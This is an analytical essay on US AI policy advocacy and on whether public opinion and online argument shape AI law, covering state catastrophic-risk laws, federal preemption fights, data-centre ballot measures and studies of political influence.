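Legislators who want to regulate frontier models have to define the danger, and few have staff who can do that from scratch. SB 1047 listed harms involving weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks, and serious crimes committed by an AI acting on its own. The laws of California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical terms, which include harms similar to those in SB 1047 and add models that escape human control. A small group that helps write the first bill can therefore affect laws in states where it has hardly any members.

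*The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project's attack on the safety network, claims that the network has begun to replicate SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Trade associations also promote the same bill in many states, so whether this is sinister depends partly on one's view of SB 53. Some of the shared language did not originate with the safety groups. The computing power threshold in SB 1047 and the later laws, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, first appeared in Biden's executive order.

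Expertise works in a similar way. Wisor told Illinois legislators that three leading companies had reported that their models could give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. A senator could repeat that in a debate regardless of what people on X thought of "doomers". Fellows also have the advantage of being in the office when a question comes up, and many stay in government jobs after their fellowships end.

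This kind of influence is weakest when a powerful opponent objects to a particular clause. A good definition can spread with little notice because few companies lose much by it, but a ban on releasing some models could cost a developer billions, so the developer's lobbyists will read every draft. All three states kept the definition of catastrophic risk, but none kept the ban.

### Ethics groups, unions, child-safety groups and creators

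Other advocates have won narrower laws, some with more force. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, sponsored two California laws that Newsom signed in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. One of them, AB 2602, voids contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of an actor's own work if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the actor had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The other restricts digital replicas of dead performers. Film studios had already accepted limits on replicas to end the 2023 actors' strike, so AB 2602 may have required little more of them. Other unions had less success. In 2025, Newsom vetoed the California Labor Federation's bill on automated management decisions.

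The push for child safety led to a federal law, the Take It Down Act. Senator Ted Cruz introduced it after hearing from the family of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her. The law, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It no doubt helped that few politicians wanted to oppose the bill. But Newsom vetoed a California bill, sponsored by Common Sense Media, to keep children away from potentially harmful companion chatbots, which companies wanted to sell.

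The clearest case of the AI ethics community influencing policy is in Europe. In November 2021 more than 100 civil society organisations called for anyone using a high-risk AI system to first assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act had no such duty. The Parliament added one, as part of what *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes as its effort to build fundamental rights into a product safety law. The final Act applies the duty mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so these groups too got a much narrower rule than they had asked for.

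### Insiders or a mass movement

The AI safety community disagrees about whether to keep working this way. For years many members deliberately avoided publicity, partly because they feared that talk of superintelligence would make people race to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* acknowledges that this fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* helped motivate OpenAI's founders. But the article argues that relying on a few well-connected experts isn't working, and that the movement needs ordinary people with everyday worries.

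Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says Congress will act on AI one way or another, and whichever organised groups take part will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but wants to reach people through their concerns about children and data centres. A campaign about extinction alone has trouble drawing a crowd. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred protesters marched on Anthropic's office in March 2026 to demand an end to the AI race.

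Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would soon drop existential risk, because the causes that draw crowds, such as stopping data centres, don't necessarily make good policy on advanced AI. He also fears that a clumsy campaign would waste the community's best assets, its credibility with experts and the public's mild support for regulation. The polls give him reason to worry. A movement that followed its members' priorities could block data centres in a dozen counties without ever addressing the AI systems trained and run in existing ones.

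Some people also fear that mass campaigning could encourage violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the online forum of PauseAI, an activist group, which condemned the attack. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, because he had said on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. *Transformer*'s article argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate campaigning haven't led to a wave of attacks on oil executives.

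The article is too critical of the insiders, who had helped pass laws in California and New York by the time it came out, with Illinois about to follow. It is more convincing about a ban, which none of the three laws includes, because expertise and careful drafting have not been enough to win one. Some leading insiders have changed course. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but they now campaign openly, and they met Bernie Sanders in February 2026.

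Advocates can both draft technical policy and build broad coalitions. SB 53's sponsors wrote a technical bill and then persuaded unions, children's advocates and the state Democratic Party to support it, without asking any of them to make extinction risk their top priority. But organising takes people, and one safety advocate estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

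## When do public opinion and online argument change AI policy?

Recruiting ordinary people to a cause only makes sense if politicians respond to them. American political scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether politicians do. The best-known answer is that average citizens have almost no influence on policy. Later studies have weakened that answer but haven't produced a clear alternative.

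### Do average citizens get their way?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific proposed policy change. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and the affluent (those at the 90th percentile of income), recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. Each group's preferences seemed to matter when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the estimated effect of middle-income people's preferences fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not called it one.

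A model like this can separate the influence of two groups only where they want different things, and average citizens and the affluent rarely did. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, points out that their preferences had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after a correction for survey error. When he simulated data in which average citizens had a little over half the influence of the affluent, the method still estimated average citizens' influence as essentially zero in more than a fifth of trials. Gilens defended the original estimates in *Simulating representation*, reporting that 2,000 random redraws of the data gave almost exactly the same margins of error.

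Counting how often each group got its way avoids the statistical dispute. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people took the same side on 89.6% of the policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times (47%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. Bashir also reports a 47% success rate for the middle, but he counted the same 185 cases, so his figure isn't independent confirmation.

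The count overstates average citizens' influence. Of the middle's 87 wins, 67 were policies that the affluent wanted and the government didn't adopt. Changing policy is hard in the American system, so a group that prefers the status quo will often win without influencing the government. When only the affluent wanted a change, it happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% when only the middle did.

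Gilens made a broader objection in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, an earlier reply to the political scientist Peter Enns. He argued that average citizens can get the policies they want without having influenced them, which is the usual problem with preference attainment as a measure of influence.

In the latest round, Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, argues that researchers misled themselves by studying only the policies on which income groups differed. That choice can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when researchers combine the parts. In this invented example, the poor and the rich are always 20 points apart, and researchers have equal numbers of each kind of policy:

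| Who is keener | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

In the first two rows, policies pass more often when more of the poor support them, and the same is true of the last two. But across all four rows, 30% of policies pass whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them, so the poor appear to have no influence. The rich appear to have a lot, because adoption rises from 20% to 40% as their support grows. An adoption rate that doesn't change with the poor's support is therefore weak evidence that politicians ignore them. The example doesn't prove that politicians listen to the poor, since it could still be that only the rich have influence.

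In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), a blog discussion of his article, Enns goes further and says there is strong evidence that policy responds to the general public. He adds that more political engagement could in theory increase the public's influence. His warning may also apply to the count by Branham and colleagues, which relied on disagreements alone.

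None of this research covers the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile has little in common with the investors who gave $25 million each to an AI super PAC, and ordinary surveys include too few people that rich to study.

### Why obscure questions favour organised groups

Suppose a clause in an AI bill would save one developer $50 million a year and cost each of 250 million adults 40 cents. The public would lose $100 million, twice what the developer gained. But the developer would pay a team of lawyers to defend the clause. Most people would never hear of it, and nobody would give up an evening to save 40 cents.

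Legislators also have less to fear from voters on technical questions, such as how a bill defines a term. Few Americans rank AI among their top concerns, and hardly any could say how their senator voted on a definition. Officials still need someone to explain what the definition would do, and the people who offer usually have a stake in the answer. The political scientist William Gormley called this pattern "board room politics".

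Organised groups other than businesses can also influence policy. AI safety groups got their definition of catastrophic risk into several state laws, partly because few people were paying attention. Gilens and Page found that business groups had a much larger effect than mass-membership groups, but Bashir notes that the two had about the same influence per group. Business groups had more influence overall because there were more of them.

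A group that is losing a dispute in private can try to make it public. Theodore Lowi, another political scientist, advised such groups to turn the dispute into one about who pays. Campaigners against data centres do this when they talk about electricity bills, but it is much harder to do with the reporting deadline in a frontier AI law.

### Did Congress follow the public's attention to AI?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether public attention to AI spread to Congress between 2017 and 2019. He collected about 4.9 million tweets tagged #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He counted how many appeared each week and used keywords to find those about innovation, ethics or international competition.

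His main model estimated how many more tweets members of Congress sent in a week when the public's tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation. The last column gives the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if no link existed.

| Subject | Extra tweets by Congress | Increase | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20% | 1.5% |
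| Ethics | 0.26 | 13% | 15% |
| Competition | 0.03 | 4% | 73% |

The 22% increase amounts to one and a half extra tweets in total from 535 legislators. Schiff calculated the percentage from a weekly average of 6.7 tweets, but 1,477 tweets over three years is more than nine a week, which would make the increase about 16%.

In the other direction, when Congress had a busy week of tweeting about AI, the public tweeted only 2.4% more. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks for Schiff's reading that the public leads. Both figures describe tweets sent in the same week, and both links were about equally unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages differ largely because Congress tweeted so little about AI that one or two more tweets were a large percentage increase.

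His other model is a better guide to who led, because it uses each group's attention in the previous two weeks to predict the other groups' attention. In that model, the public's attention predicted Congress's, accounting for 9% to 10% of its variation, but Congress's attention didn't predict the public's. An outside event could still have caught the public's attention first and Congress's a week later.

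Schiff concludes that public discussion of AI influenced Congress when it was about economics but not when it was about ethics. His numbers don't support so sharp a contrast, because the estimates for innovation and ethics differ by 0.2 tweets a week, well within the uncertainty of either. He has better evidence that the public didn't drive Congress's growing interest in AI ethics. The share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's rose from 5% or 6% to 8%. Legislators probably picked up the subject from researchers, advocates or the news.

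The study defines "the public" as people who put #AI in their tweets, many of whom were presumably enthusiasts or had something to sell. It ends three years before ChatGPT came out, and it measures what legislators talked about rather than how they voted. It is still the closest thing to a direct test of whether online discussion of AI reaches Congress, and it found a small effect.

### The fight over state AI laws

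In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a huge budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, then wrote on X that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. This is an example of board room politics, because a provision to stop states from regulating a major technology got through the House before some of the bill's supporters had noticed it.

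As the moratorium drew attention, state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians all objected, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed and he had already lost.

Public opinion probably helped, mostly by making it safe for senators to vote no. Few voters were probably following the issue, but polls gave senators no reason to think anyone would punish them for protecting state laws. The pressure came from governors and attorneys general who would have lost power, and from groups that already had state laws to defend.

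The White House and members of Congress have tried several times since then:

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress revive the idea | No law |
| December 2025 | President Trump's executive order | A task force to sue states, and a threat to withhold some broadband money |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Recommendations to Congress |
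| June 2026 | Draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | The sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | A proposal, open for comment |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act | Not passed |

Quinlan (2025) described the first of these attempts to preempt state AI laws in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers most of the others and notes that none of the main attempts over the past year was a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor an agency has the power to override state laws.

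A legal challenge can persuade legislators that a law isn't worth defending, even before a court rules on it. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. According to EPIC, the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the original when he signed it.

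The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required audits of the biggest developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

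The FRONTIER Act draws on that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would set national rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not add obligations for developers in those areas, which the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover. They could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

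On 19 November, after her party had won the midterms, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would keep state laws in force if they protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast points out that somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. For example, a yearly Illinois audit might look stricter than a federal audit every two years, unless the federal auditors had to check more.

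Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) suggest that this could bring a federal standard without ending the differences between states. They also note that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign. If Congress sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, instead of blocking new state AI laws, voters will have made that possible mostly by voting on other issues.

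### When voters decide for themselves

Voters had a much more direct say over data centres. Stan reports that on 3 November 2026 they voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Gage adds that the measures were in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio, and that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opinion almost certainly changed policy in these places, because voters made the decision themselves and no lobbyist could rewrite it in committee afterwards. The question was also unusually easy to understand, so even people with no view on audits of frontier models could have a firm view on a large building at the end of their road.

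The 40 wins don't mean that nearly all voters agreed. Opponents would have won every measure even if their share of the vote had ranged from 51% in one town to 71% in another. The towns weren't a random sample either, because people tend to put a question on the ballot where a project has already made them angry. A developer who loses in one county can look for another, so the votes may move data centres more than they reduce their number.

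Data centres got less attention than existential risk in the TikTok and YouTube videos in Hall's sample. But campaigners have stopped data centre projects, while nobody has yet won a ban on dangerous AI models.

### What followed a famous resignation

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (issue 81, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

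The clearest changes in the following weeks were at the companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Both steps addressed the kind of complaint Coxon had made, but such agreements take time to negotiate, and the companies may have started before he left. The agreements are also voluntary, so the companies can end them.

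Government action is harder to credit to him. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, but CBS News reported that the investigation had begun in the summer, before the resignation. The FRONTIER Act also came before the resignation, and Trahan's proposal to strengthen it came after an election that changed who would control the House.

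Three months is a short time to pass a law. The legislatures of California and New York had finished their regular sessions before Coxon resigned, and members of Congress were campaigning. If his warning matters, the effect may appear in bills introduced in 2027. So far, the warning has drawn attention, but no new law can be traced to it, and it made AI the main issue for at most a few voters in November.

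### How posts reach decisions

Online posts can affect policy without changing what the public thinks, for example when journalists and legislators' aides mistake them for public opinion. If nobody in a legislator's office has seen a poll, a few hundred angry replies can look like widespread opposition.

Schiff's results support only part of this story. Congress tweeted about 13% more about AI in weeks when the New York Times covered it more, but bursts of public tweeting in those years had no measurable link with the newspaper's coverage. Schiff also cites earlier research by Barberá and colleagues on 100 policy topics, in which the general public didn't set Congress's priorities, but more attentive groups, such as a party's own supporters, had a modest effect, which would favour people who post a lot.

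Officials post too, and their readers have reason to take notice. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears of AI. David Sacks replied on X with his accusation of regulatory capture, calling the company's strategy "based on fear-mongering". TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) describes the effect of this and other posts that week, including one in which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended sending subpoenas to safety nonprofits that had criticised the company. Many nonprofit leaders would speak to TechCrunch only anonymously, for fear of retaliation.

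Sacks already worked in the White House, so he didn't need X to influence AI policy. Companies and Republican legislators could tell from his post which side the administration was on, and what might happen to them if they supported a state safety law. Anthropic still backed the Illinois law the following year. A small nonprofit with one nervous donor might have decided not to sign a letter, and nobody would have recorded that decision.

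Insiders also use posts to find out who agrees with them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why this can matter so much. Suppose ten employees all have doubts about their company. The boldest will object publicly even if no one else has, the second will object once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up objecting if the boldest posts, but none do if she stays silent, even though their opinions are the same in both cases.

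Something like this may happen inside AI companies. During the row over the subpoenas, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that what his employer was doing "doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Employees who signed the July 2026 petition on slowing AI development could see that others agreed with them. These employees are a tiny, unrepresentative group, but companies can't easily replace them, and officials ask them for advice.

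### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A common complaint is that online argument influences policy by drawing attention away from other problems. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said in 2023 that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Some people in the industry agreed, including Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who warned that speculation about the future could crowd out more immediate problems.

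Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other AI harms is a separate question from whether AI could cause extinction, though people often argue about both at once. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the fear of extinction "speculative ideology" and says that job losses, bias and concentrated power demand action now. Talking about extinction could leave legislators with less time to address discrimination even if the risk is serious, and it might not take attention from anything else even if the risk is speculative. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that wanted people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, asks why people shouldn't care about both.

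Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already worried them more.

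The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that worrying about one risk makes readers worry less about another. But a participant could say that everything worried her, while a Senate committee that spends its morning on bioweapons can't spend the same morning on hiring software. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

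There is less evidence on institutions, but most of it also suggests that warnings about extinction did not distract from AI's present harms. In late 2023 a researcher in AI governance, who was closer to the safety camp than to its critics, looked for signs of such distraction after that spring's warnings. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to her group up to then. Britain's AI Safety Summit is better evidence of distraction, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction.

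Since then, legislators have kept passing laws on present harms, including California's on actors' digital replicas and the federal Take It Down Act. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier models. Colorado weakened a law about AI decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, but it did so under pressure from businesses and the Justice Department, neither of which argued that extinction risk deserved more attention.

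Catastrophic risk may turn out to be a worse subject for states to regulate than the use of AI by employers and landlords to turn people down. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors wrote it in July, states would lose much of their power to make AI developers disclose and audit catastrophic risks, but they could still regulate those employers and landlords.
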